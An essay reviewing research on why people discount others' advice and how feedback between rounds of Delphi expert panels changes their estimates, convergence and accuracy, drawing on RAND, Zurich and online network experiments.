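Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know why they gave their own answer but not why the adviser gave theirs. If people weigh opinions by the evidence they can recall, they will usually favour their own. People who know more should then discount advice more, because they can recall more evidence for their answer. When Yaniv divided his students by the accuracy of their first answers, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half 0.33.

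That result fits the explanation, but also the simpler idea that some people know they are good at dates. A better test is to take away people's reasons for their first estimate, as Soll and Mannes did in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011). According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), judges who no longer had the cues behind their first estimate discounted advice as much as those who still had them.

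Trouche and colleagues went further by swapping the labels on participants' own answers and other people's. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside someone else's and could revise it. On one or two questions, the answer labelled as the other person's was the participant's own, and the answer labelled as the participant's was a different number. Someone who had said 74 years might read that they had said 67 and another participant 74. Between 16% and 32% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

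People mostly stuck with whichever number they believed was theirs. Across four experiments, they gave the number they were told was advice an average weight of between 0.22 and 0.39 on the swapped questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.23 on the ordinary ones. If people favour their own answer because they remember their reasons for it, the weight on the swapped questions should have been above 0.5, since the supposed advice was really their own answer.

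The weights on swapped questions were somewhat higher, so remembered reasons may play some part. Trouche and colleagues suspect the cause is repetition instead, because people find a statement more believable if they have come across it before. In their second experiment, both numbers on a swapped question were the participant's own earlier answers, one of them to a different question, and the weight fell from 0.39 to 0.26.

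People might also invent reasons for whatever answer they think they gave. To test this, Trouche and colleagues told participants in the last experiment to answer as quickly as possible, and discounting didn't decrease. The test was fairly weak, because participants still took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 without the instruction, which left them plenty of time to think of a reason.

I would also expect a guess about life expectancy in Brazil to have few reasons behind it in the first place.

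An expert who has worked on a subject for years has far more to remember, so the result with swapped labels is evidence against Yaniv's explanation mainly for casual guesses.

If the explanation is right, people treat the adviser's number as evidence but give it too little weight because they can't see the reasons behind it. Showing them those reasons should lead them to give it more weight.

### Stopping too close to one's own number

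Judges might also start from their own number and adjust towards the adviser's, but stop too soon. This is the usual account of anchoring. It also implies that judges underweight advice, and it predicts many small adjustments rather than many unchanged estimates.

Trouche and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains why people keep their first estimate, because anchoring effects usually fade quickly, while people still discount advice after doing several other tasks between their first and final answers. This argument is weaker when people see their first answer again, as they did in that study and do on many Delphi forms. Organisers can test the anchoring explanation directly by hiding the earlier rating, which researchers have since tried in real panels.

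Soll and Mannes provide better evidence. Their participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. People apparently stick to an estimate only if they think of it as their own, not just because they have seen it.

How people use advice also depends on whether they have already formed their own estimate. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people estimate the calories in foods with the help of other people's opinions. Some could form their own estimate first, while others, in a "blindfold" condition, could not. Trouche and colleagues report that the blindfolded participants used the opinions in a largely unbiased way. A Delphi study can't easily copy the blindfold condition, because the first round exists to collect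 independent estimates.

### Belief in one's superior skill

People who think they are better judges than their adviser will discount the advice, which is reasonable if they believe this. Soll and Mannes asked participants to rate their own ability and the adviser's. Participants overrated themselves, but not by enough to explain how little they changed their estimates.

Feelings of competence still have some influence, as *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) reports. People can also take too much advice. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes experiments in which participants did so because they initially overestimated their advisers' expertise. Accurate information about each adviser removed the bias.

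People who think they are more skilled than their adviser have reason to give the advice less weight, but rarely to ignore it. If a judge's errors have half the variance of the adviser's, and the two sets of errors are independent, the judge should still move a third of the way towards the advice.

### Commitment to a stated position

People who have taken a position may want to stay consistent with it, whatever the evidence. Of the proposed causes, this one most clearly implies that people don't treat others' opinions as evidence, because their answer no longer depends on what is true.

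Yaniv argues that commitment can't explain his results, because his participants typed their answers in private, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify themselves, so they had no reputation to protect. He infers this from the experiment's design and didn't test it by comparing committed and uncommitted people. Some people may want to be consistent even when nobody is watching. The swapped labels show that people will defend an answer they never gave, but those people believed the answer was theirs.

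Commitment to a first estimate could be stronger in a Delphi study than in these experiments. The panel is anonymous, but an expert may already have defended the same view in print for a decade.

### Advice that is too far away

Yaniv also varied how far the advice was from the judge's own estimate. In one experiment he chose real estimates from a pool of 120, and in another he made up the advice by adding years to the judge's answer or subtracting them. The average distances were similar in both experiments, at roughly 20 years for near advice, 45 for intermediate and 70 to 90 for far. The weights were as follows.

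| Advice and judges | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates, more knowledgeable judges | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates, less knowledgeable judges | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up advice, more knowledgeable judges | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Made-up advice, less knowledgeable judges | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both experiments, more knowledgeable judges gave less weight than less knowledgeable ones to advice that was far from their own estimates. Yaniv suggests that more knowledgeable judges see a large gap and conclude that the adviser must be wrong, while less knowledgeable judges doubt themselves. The more knowledgeable judges have some reason to trust their own answers, which are usually closer to the truth. With real advice, their average error fell only from 35 years to 33, while that of the others fell from 64 to 47.

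The made-up advice was the judge's own answer plus or minus a constant. It pointed away from the truth as often as towards it, so on average it deserved no weight. Judges had no way of knowing this, and they moved about 30% of the way towards the advice. They gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, but their average error hardly changed.

People may discard an opinion altogether because it is far from their own, as if it were not evidence. The opinions they discard for this reason are the ones that would change their estimates most. In one of the experiments that Himmelstein reanalysed, people estimating distances between European capitals also discounted advice that was very close to their own answer, perhaps because they saw no need to change it.

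### Caution as a default

Since none of these causes explained their results, Trouche and colleagues propose that people have evolved to distrust what others tell them unless they have grounds for trust or hear a good argument. Other people's interests differ from ours, so being cautious by default would protect us from being misled. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery (2021), argues similarly that participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but they also live in a world where trusting too much can do them great harm.

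This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that other explanations have failed. It also describes the purpose of discounting advice rather than the mental process behind it. Several of the causes probably operate at once, and the mix may well differ between a student guessing a date and an expert defending a forecast.

People often give advice a weight of exactly zero. This is hard to explain by weak adjustment or a modest belief in one's own skill, because both predict small moves. Commitment to the first estimate, rejection of distant opinions and a quick decision not to engage can all lead people to ignore advice completely. The first two involve a view about the advice or one's own position, but someone who decides not to engage hasn't judged the advice to be worthless and might look again if given a reason.

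### More than one adviser

Delphi panellists see the answers of a group, which deserve more weight than a single adviser's. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) gave judges two, four or eight opinions from other people. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that judges gave these opinions about the same total weight however many there were. If everyone were equally accurate and independent, the other people's opinions would deserve about 67% of the weight when there were two, 80% when there were four and 89% when there were eight. Judges therefore underweighted the opinions more as the number of opinions grew.

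People seem to know that larger groups are more accurate. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) found that participants rated them as more accurate when asked, especially when the group's size was obvious.

Yaniv and Milyavsky's judges also discarded opinions far from their own, which the two researchers call egocentric trimming. Trimming can improve accuracy if the judge drops the opinions furthest from the consensus. But when the judge's own opinion is the outlier, egocentric trimming discards the consensus and leaves the judge's error uncorrected.

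Judges can also trust a group too much. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, but become more confident when opinions that were not sampled independently agree. A panel whose members trained together may therefore be more persuasive than a diverse one but provide less evidence.

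### Reasons, majorities and group size

Bolger and colleagues brought the judge-adviser experiment closer to a Delphi study by giving participants many answers at once, with written reasons. They identify three kinds of factors that influence whether someone changes an answer. Individual factors include knowledge, confidence and openness to other views. Situation factors include how hard the question is, the time available and the balance of opinion. Method factors are those the organisers control, such as group size, the type of feedback and the number of rounds.

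In their model, the probability of a change depends on all three factors and how those factors interact. For instance, a large group with varied opinions might help only panellists who have time to read them. They model accuracy separately, as the number of answers changed from wrong to right minus the number changed from right to wrong. The framework is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't predict which factors will matter or in which direction.

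The researchers estimated that they would need 840 participants to compare real panels of 5 and 9 people with enough statistical power, so they simulated the panels instead. Thirty people first answered ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events and gave reasons. Then 252 others answered the same questions, each as the only live member of a group of 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19, and saw a selection of the earlier answers before deciding whether to change their own. Twice as many of the answers they saw disagreed with theirs as agreed. In the low-diversity groups, everyone on the same side gave a version of the same reason, while in the high-diversity groups each side had three different reasons.

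Even in the condition with the most changes, participants changed only slightly more than one answer in ten. The probability of a change fell between groups of 7 and 10 and rose again from 13 to 19, and this U-shape was more pronounced in the high-diversity groups. Diversity by itself did not affect the probability of a change. Neither group size nor diversity affected the amount of improvement, and changes for the worse roughly cancelled out the improvements. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but less confident participants did not.

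Bolger and colleagues suggest that participants weighed the arguments in small groups, felt overloaded in medium-sized ones, and only counted how many people held each view in the largest. They didn't test this explanation and had predicted a different pattern, so it is best treated as a guess.

The lack of improvement is less damning than it sounds, because the majority always opposed the participant and so gave no clue to which answer was right. Anyone who always followed the majority would have swapped every correct answer for a wrong one and every wrong answer for a correct one. On eight of the ten questions most participants were right to begin with, so following the majority would have made the whole sample less accurate. Only the written reasons could have helped, and the forecast with the better argument doesn't always turn out to be right.

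A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change in confidence. Participants were 77% confident on average. If someone who is 77% sure of "yes" treats the group's one-third support for "yes" as a probability and moves 30% of the way towards it, they will be about 64% sure and still answer "yes". This can't be the whole explanation, because less confident people would then have switched more often, and they didn't.

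### From students to experts

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers answering questions outside any speciality. Bailey and colleagues found no sign that students take more or less advice than other people, but they didn't analyse the judge's expertise. In their data, 199 professionals in Chile and the Netherlands gave advice an average weight of 0.40, almost exactly the overall figure, but they were estimating the cost of holidays and furniture, which hardly drew on their professional expertise.

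Yaniv's more knowledgeable judges discounted advice more, which suggests that experts would too. But the advice came from other students in the experiment, who knew less than these judges did. Experts who are used to knowing more than the people around them may keep discounting opinions even on a panel of their equals.

Delphi panellists might, however, move further towards others' answers than Yaniv's students did, because of the type of question they are asked. With neutrally described advisers, Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of a share price. Most Delphi questions are of the second kind. Bolger and colleagues say that opinions tend to change substantially in real Delphi studies, and suspect that their task or participants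 produced their own low figure. On a question with no correct answer, though, a larger change may reflect a wish to agree rather than respect for the evidence.

Delphi feedback also often includes more than a single number. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, who predicted things like sports results and deaths from COVID-19. In all but one, participants tended to choose an adviser's forecast over their own more often when the adviser gave a confidence interval. A Delphi form often shows an interquartile range, which looks similar but measures how much the panellists disagree, so it may not have the same effect. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, accept that panellists will probably move too little, and recommend giving them detailed reasons as some indication of the true answer.

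Rating scales can hide small changes of opinion, a problem the date questions didn't have. Suppose a panellist rates an item 6 out of 9, sees a median of 7, and gives the median a weight of 0.3. Their new opinion is 6.3, but the form accepts only whole numbers, so they enter 6 again. The organisers record no change and a weight of advice of 0, although the panellist gave the group's answer about as much weight as people usually do in the laboratory.

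## Laboratory panels: who changes, in which direction, and with what gain

When a laboratory panel answers questions with exact numerical answers, researchers can record small changes that a nine-point form would hide and check whether those changes brought the panel closer to the truth. Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND began a large series of such tests in the spring of 1968.

### RAND's almanac questions

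RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers, but they usually knew something related. They worked in 14 groups of 11 to 30, typically on 20 questions at a time. Between rounds they saw their group's median and its lower and upper quartiles.

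*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. In the second round the answers moved a long way towards the middle, and in most cases the spread kept shrinking with each further round.

Accuracy improved much less. When Dalkey compared the first and second medians on 220 questions, the second was closer to the truth on 89, equally close on 80 and further away on 51. Of the medians that moved, 64% moved closer to the truth, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened. The improvements were small, partly because many first medians were already fairly good. When the first median was very close to the truth, a change usually made it worse.

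Most of the gain seems to come from the first revision. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people guessed proportions in groups of six and saw one another's guesses. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and then only to 9.8. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* compared four ways for work groups to forecast sales, and the first Delphi round was among the steps that improved accuracy most.

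RAND also compared questionnaires with discussion. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five that alternated between the two methods. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussion consensus was more accurate on 7, a split that could easily be chance. Dalkey cites a dissertation by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups did better on 13 of them, and the groups that could work however they liked did better on 2. When two of the Delphi groups then met to discuss some of the indices, most of their forecasts got worse.

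### Holdouts and swingers

Panellists far from the median were the most likely to change their answers. In the RAND data, the likelihood of changing rose almost linearly with distance from the median, until the answer was about twice as far from the median as the nearer quartile was. Beyond that, the pattern became erratic. Many people moved exactly to the nearest quartile, presumably because they had just seen it in the feedback. Less accurate students also changed their answers more often than accurate ones.

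A study in Linstone and Turoff's handbook found that whether students changed an answer also depended on where it lay relative to the group's answers, even for questions about what people's values should be. After the first feedback, the students changed between half and three quarters of the answers that lay outside the interquartile range, compared with 13 to 30% of those inside it.

Dalkey attributes the gain in accuracy to a difference between holdouts, who kept their first answers, and swingers, who changed theirs. Holdouts were, on the whole, more accurate in the first round. If the swingers then move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the holdouts, and so usually towards the truth.

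Suppose the true value is 100 and three panellists answer 95, 140 and 160. Their mean is 132. The first panellist stays at 95, while the other two move to 120 and 130. The mean is now 115, so the group's error has fallen from 32 to 15 without any change from its most accurate member.

The same feedback could have the opposite effect. If the panellist who said 95 notices being outnumbered and moves to 130, while the other two stay at 140 and 160, the mean rises to 143. The answers converge in both cases, with the range shrinking from 65 to 35 in the first and to 30 in the second. An organiser who doesn't know the truth can't tell from the convergence which case has occurred.

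A little algebra shows how much holdouts can gain from convergence alone. Let h be the holdouts' share of the panel, and suppose each swinger moves a fraction w of the way towards the group's mean. Before the move, the holdouts' average answer has a weight of h in the group's mean. Afterwards its weight is

h + w × h × (1 − h).

Suppose one panellist in three holds out and the other two, the swingers, move 30% of the way towards the group's mean (w = 0.3, a typical weight of advice). The holdout's weight then rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and the mean falls from 132 to 128. Even if both swingers adopted the old mean, the new mean would be 119, so the swingers in the example had to go past the old mean to bring the group to 115. Small gains like those at RAND are about what one would expect when people move only part of the way.

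The median is even harder to shift. If the panellist who said 160 moves to the median of 140, the answers are 95, 140 and 140, and the median is still 140. It changes only when somebody crosses it, so panellists can't improve it by moving towards it.

Something else must therefore have happened in the RAND groups. Dalkey found that, among people who started equally far from the median, those further from the true answer moved more. He described a strong pull towards the median and a much weaker one towards the true answer. He thought that the second round let people use information they had left out of their first answers, but he couldn't say how. The whole group also gained on its holdouts. It was more accurate than they were on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. If swingers had only converged on the mean, holdouts who started out ahead of the group would have stayed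 ahead.

The pull of the median also made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, a narrow spread of answers went with a smaller error, but in the second round the error at any given spread was larger than before. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much and proposed telling panellists only their own percentile, which would give them a reason to reconsider but no number to aim at.

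Keeping a first answer helps the group only when the people who keep it know more than the others. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, tested this with 52 students, who answered each of five multiple-choice questions ten times and saw how others had answered after each round. A correct answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned none, so a definite answer earned more on average than "I am not sure" only if the student was more than 60% likely to be right.

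Panellists who began with the right answer were still right about 90% of the time in later rounds. Those who began unsure gained the most, with about half ending up right, compared with about a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer. Panellists who were confident in a wrong answer also held on to it, which kept the group from improving.

Such people are common on some questions. One of the five was a well-known logic puzzle about cards, which most people quickly get wrong because an incorrect answer looks obvious. On questions like that, the few who are right learn from the feedback that they are in the minority. Girard and colleagues found that exchanging answers made confident errors more common, and that the type of question affected the outcome more than participants' characteristics did.

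*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to holdouts, who resist others' opinions, than to swingers. This should work on RAND's almanac questions, where holdouts tended to be more accurate, but it could easily make the group less accurate on the card puzzle.

### What happens without feedback

Some ratings in a Delphi study would change between rounds even if panellists received no feedback. A rating reflects a person's settled opinion plus whatever affected them that day, such as a misread question or a recent news story. Someone who gives an unusually high rating probably has a settled opinion above the group's average and was also pushed upwards by chance. In the next round the chance influences will be different, so the rating will tend to be closer to the average.

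The size of this drift depends on how well people's first ratings predict their second when they get no feedback. Suppose the two ratings correlate at 0.8, and the group's mean and spread stay the same. A panellist who was 20 points above the mean will then, on average, be 16 points above it the second time. If an organiser had shown this panellist the mean and it had no effect, the 4-point move would still produce a weight of advice of 0.2. If the panellist had moved 6 points towards the mean, about 4 of them would have occurred without feedback.

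Drift of this kind does not change the overall spread, because chance also moves some people away from the middle. It misleads researchers mainly when they track only the most extreme panellists. Repetition can also have a real benefit if people think harder the second time. Researchers can measure both effects with a repeat-only control group, which answers again without seeing anyone else's answers.

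Dalkey ran such a control. One group answered the same 20 questions again a day later without feedback, and another did so after half an hour. A third group received the usual feedback in its second round. All three groups then had a third round with feedback.

| Group | Rounds compared | Feedback before the later round | Median closer to the truth | No change in accuracy | Median further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
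| Repeated after a day | 1 and 2 | No | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Repeated after a day | 2 and 3 | Yes | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Repeated after half an hour | 1 and 2 | No | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Repeated after half an hour | 2 and 3 | Yes | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Feedback throughout | 1 and 2 | Yes | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Feedback throughout | 2 and 3 | Yes | 5 | 11 | 4 |

Dalkey correctly concluded that repetition alone brought no improvement, but the conclusion that the same groups clearly improved once they had feedback is too strong. The group that waited a day had as many losses as gains after it received feedback. When the three groups first saw feedback, their medians improved on 23 questions and got worse on 16, a difference that chance would often produce. Most of the evidence for feedback comes from the 220 questions, which had no control for repetition alone.

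Later experiments had better controls. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, seated in groups of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. For two questions the students saw none of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's mean after each round, and for two they saw every answer. They always saw their own latest answer.

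When the students didn't see each other's answers, the spread and the group's error hardly changed over five rounds. Random drift wouldn't reduce the spread anyway, so the result for error is more informative. It suggests that rethinking the question four more times barely improved the group's accuracy.

Unexpectedly, first answers were more widely spread in the control condition, where students knew that nobody would see their answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to see their answers may avoid extreme ones. If so, a Delphi panel's first round is somewhat less independent than it looks, even before the organisers show anyone a median.

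People who already agree with the majority also change their answers sometimes. In another study in the handbook, a class of transport planners rated the importance of nine goals, such as reducing pollution, over four rounds. About 15% of those who had chosen the most popular rating for a goal changed it by the next round. The researchers treated this as background noise and counted a goal's ratings as stable when the net change was below 15%.

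### Confidence, expertise and the majority

The holdout explanation is right only if people who know less change their ratings more. They might do so because they realise they know less, in which case asking panellists how confident they are would be useful.

In several experiments, Dalkey picked out the most confident students and expected them to be more accurate than the whole group, but they never were. The correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another. The group's median answer tended to be closer to the truth on questions where average confidence was higher, so confidence ratings were more useful for identifying hard questions than for deciding which panellists to believe.

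Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, criticised research limited to whether one technique, such as Delphi, beats another. They wanted to know which people change their forecasts and why. They compared panellists who repeated their forecasts without feedback with those who received either statistical feedback or feedback that included written reasons. Panellists whose first forecasts were more accurate changed less, as they should if Dalkey's explanation is correct.

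Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, added majority opinion to expertise and confidence as possible influences on whether panellists change their ratings. A panellist who knows the subject well has a reason to keep the first rating, but feeling unsure and seeing most of the others disagree are both reasons to change it. Whether changing it helps depends on whether the majority is right, and neither the panellist's doubts nor the size of the majority shows whether it is.

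In 2011, Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood studied people who forecast the results of Australian rules football matches, and reported that the less confident forecasters were more likely to change their minds. In Bolger and colleagues' 2023 experiment, however, confidence made no such difference.

The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who follows a sport sees results regularly and can learn how good their forecasts are, whereas the later experiment asked about ten unrelated upcoming events. Bolger and colleagues suggest that expertise on each question, rated by the participants themselves or by someone else, might identify knowledgeable people better than confidence does. They also didn't show participants how confident the others were, which some real Delphi studies do.

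Showing panellists each other's confidence has its own risks. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) studied how 59 people revised their answers to factual questions after seeing other people's answers and confidence. Opinions moved most strongly towards a single very confident person or a large enough cluster of people with similar answers, and either can be wrong. In their review of social psychology, Bolger and Wright warn that confidence may signal a panellist's status rather than expertise, and that pressure towards consensus persists in Delphi studies despite anonymity.

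Confidence can also rise without any gain in knowledge. Bolger and colleagues describe an experiment by Boje and Murnighan (1982) with Delphi groups of 3, 7 and 11 people. The larger groups were slightly less accurate and more confident, although there were too few groups to draw firm conclusions about the effect of group size.

### When written reasons help

RAND's first tests of written reasons were discouraging. In one experiment, Dalkey asked students whose second answers lay outside the first-round interquartile range to write down their reasons, and circulated a summary before the third round. The group that saw the reasons was no more accurate than a control group that saw only the median and quartiles. In the earlier comparison of questionnaires with discussion, the questionnaire groups also exchanged reasons, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse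 afterwards.

Rowe and Wright had a more encouraging result. Panellists who received reasons changed their forecasts less than those who received only statistics or no feedback, but their changes were more likely to improve accuracy. Judged by the usual measures of movement and convergence, reasons would have looked like the weakest form of feedback.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether reasons change people's minds. Bolger and colleagues cite work by Van Swol and Sniezek in which people were much more willing to accept advice that came with reasons, especially written ones. But in Bolger and colleagues' own experiment, participants saw a reason beside every answer and still rarely changed their minds. They didn't improve overall, and on one of the ten questions changes for the worse far outnumbered changes for the better.

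| Experiment | Task | Effect of reasons on change | Effect of reasons on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkey | Almanac questions | Not reported separately | No improvement |
| Rowe and Wright | Forecasts | Fewer changes | Better changes |
| Van Swol and Sniezek | Advice from another person | More acceptance | Not reported by Bolger and colleagues |
| Bolger and colleagues | Yes-or-no forecasts | Few changes, but no group without reasons | No net improvement |

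The content of the reasons probably explains part of the disagreement. A student who guesses how many telephones Africa had can explain the guess only with another guess. Dalkey pointed out that his panels had exchanged only opinions and that new facts might have a different effect. Bolger and colleagues mention in passing that the football forecasters also often wrote weak reasons.

It also matters whether readers can recognise a good reason. Psychologists call a task demonstrable if someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. On a demonstrable task, such as arithmetic, one member who can explain the correct solution may persuade everyone. Girard's students saw only how many people had chosen each option, so a student who had solved the card puzzle could not show the others how. Forecasts are less demonstrable than arithmetic or logic puzzles.

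In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, a review of the field, Wright and Rowe conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when a group's members are varied and the minority is protected from pressure.

### A false majority

If people respond to the feedback itself, they should also respond to feedback that is wrong. The researchers in the transport planning study tested this on one of the nine goals, keeping construction and operating costs low. They chose this goal because they thought it important and the class had largely agreed about it in the first round. Before the second round, they altered the distribution of ratings they showed the class so that the average looked much lower than it was.

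Some of the planners lowered their ratings, although the false distribution came without comments and so gave them no reason to think costs less important. Before the third round, the researchers showed them the real second-round ratings, which were higher than the false ones. Most ratings then returned to near their starting level but stayed slightly below it through the fourth round.

The researchers inferred that panellists take an interest in the group's opinion and want to be closer to it. That is possible, but the planners had no reason to suspect a trick, so someone who respected the rest of the class could reasonably have taken the low ratings as a sign of having missed something. Yaniv's students also moved towards made-up advice, on questions where there was no majority to conform to. The experiment shows that people can move towards a number that reflects nobody's opinion, but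 not whether they were conforming or learning from what they took to be evidence.

The return to the original ratings is perhaps more telling. If the planners had become convinced in the second round that costs mattered less, the corrected figures would have given them some reason to reconsider, but probably not to go nearly all the way back. They may have changed their ratings without changing their minds much. A survey after the final round supports this a little, since the people whose ratings had conformed most closely to the majority's were less satisfied with the process. The researchers worried that anonymity might make it easier to give in on the form while privately keeping one's opinion. The experiment can only suggest that this happened, because it had a single class of 21, one altered goal and no control group.

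### A narrower range that excludes the truth

Genuine feedback can also mislead. If all panellists move part of the way towards the mean and the mean stays the same, their ratings become less spread out. An organiser who calculates a margin of error from that spread will then get a smaller one, even though the mean is no more accurate.

The Zurich experiment shows this with real people. The students earned points for every estimate within 40% of the truth, more for closer ones, and none for agreeing with each other, so they had good reason to use the others' answers well. When they could see those answers, the spread of estimates shrank considerably, but the group's error didn't fall significantly.

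Lorenz and colleagues rely on an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers.

For any set of numbers, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must fall by exactly as much as the variance. Individual panellists can therefore benefit from a round that doesn't reduce the group's error.

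For example, the three panellists who answered 95, 140 and 160 have an average squared error of 1,742. The variance of their answers is 739, and the squared error of their mean is 1,003. If each moves 30% of the way towards the mean of 132, the answers become 106, 137.5 and 151.5. The average squared error falls to 1,365 and the variance to 362, but the squared error of the mean is still 1,003.

The true value, 100, was also near the bottom of the range of answers before the round and is now outside it. Anyone who looked at the whole earlier range would have considered 100 possible. In the Zurich groups, the truth also tended to move towards the edge of the range as the answers converged, and the students became more confident between their first and last answers. A government that takes narrow agreement among its advisers as a sign of reliability would be worse informed after such a round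 than before it.

These results are less unfavourable to Delphi than the paper's title suggests. The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean, and some of the statistical tests detected this. Girard and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed the paper's interpretation, and that a similar study using different tests found that more feedback led to better group decisions.

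The ordinary mean was also an odd choice of feedback for these questions. When students estimated Switzerland's population density, the correct answer was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. Their median first answer was 130, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean up to 2,644. A student who had answered 130 and moved 30% of the way towards that mean would have said 884. Because of such outliers, Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and gives 132 for this question. They fed back the ordinary mean because students would understand it more easily.

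### When exchange improves the average

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In a decentralised network, everyone had the same number of connections and could see the average answer of the people they were connected to. In a centralised network, one person was connected to everyone else. A control group answered again without seeing anyone else's answers.

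The decentralised groups became more accurate on average, and the centralised ones less so. If everyone in a decentralised network gave others' answers the same weight, the group's mean would not change, as in DeGroot's model of repeated averaging. The mean improved because people with more accurate first answers moved less. Dalkey had explained his holdouts the same way, but this experiment had random assignment and a proper control group.

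The centralised network did worse because everyone depended heavily on one person, who might be wrong. A Delphi study in which all panellists see the same median is closer to a decentralised network, although panellists who refuse to change their ratings still gain some extra influence.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, set out to reconcile these results. They reanalysed four experiments, including the ones from Zurich and by Becker's team, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. They describe the group's final estimate as

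ω × (one member's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (mean of everyone's first estimates),

where ω (omega) measures how far influence is concentrated on one person. At 0, everyone counts equally, and at 1 a single member decides. They treat any exchange of answers as raising ω somewhat, because some people always turn out to be more persuasive or more stubborn than others.

Whether that helps depends on the first answers. Suppose 50 people make independent estimates that scatter evenly around the truth. If one of them, chosen at random, has an ω of one third, the expected squared error of the group's estimate is more than six times what it would be with equal weights, because the other 49 can't cancel that person's error.

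In the question about Switzerland's population density, by contrast, a few extremely high guesses raise the plain mean to 2,644. A member chosen at random is far more likely to have guessed near 130. With an ω of one third, that person would bring the group's estimate down to about 1,800, which is still far too high but closer to the correct answer of 184. When first answers have a long tail like this, reducing the influence of the extreme guesses helps, even if the person who gains influence is no expert.

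The data fitted this account. For each task, Almaatouq and colleagues calculated whether the first answers were closer to a symmetrical bell curve or to a skewed distribution with a long tail. Groups were more likely to improve after exchanging answers when the distribution had a long tail, as it did in most of the tasks. Decentralised influence led to smaller errors than centralised influence when the distribution was symmetrical, and to larger errors when it had a long tail. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why discussion sometimes works better than exchanging numbers and sometimes works worse.

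The gain from moderating extreme answers mostly disappears if organisers report the median, because the median of the first answers is already unaffected by how extreme the outliers are. Panels that rate items from 1 to 9 or give probabilities also gain little this way, because the scale limits how far off an answer can be.

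## Randomised trials inside working panels

Some organisers have run randomised trials inside their own Delphi studies to see how feedback affects experts who may have worked on their subject for years and whose ratings are meant to be used. Students who guess how many telephones Africa had in 1965 have no such stake in the answer. The organisers prepare two or more versions of the second questionnaire, which differ in one respect, and randomly assign one to each panellist. Stubborn, confident and well-informed experts are then about equally likely to get each version, so a difference between the groups' later ratings comes from the questionnaire or from luck.

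### Hiding the expert's own first rating

*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* justifies showing panellists their own previous ratings on the practical ground that weeks may have passed since the last round. The organisers of one AI-risk study even filled in the earlier answers in advance. But if anchoring keeps panellists close to their earlier ratings, hiding those ratings should lead to larger changes.

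Jurian Meijering and Hilde Tobi of Wageningen University tested this in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018). Their panel judged how relevant components such as air quality or housing are to the sustainability of European cities. Some experts received feedback that included their own initial ratings, and the others received feedback without them.

*Defining and measuring urban sustainability in Europe* (2018), which reports the panel's conclusions, states that 419 experts were invited. Only 72 answered the third and last round, according to *A summary of the study in which I have contributed* (2016), a panellist's repost of the organisers' results. By the end, the group receiving each version of the feedback therefore probably had only a few dozen experts.

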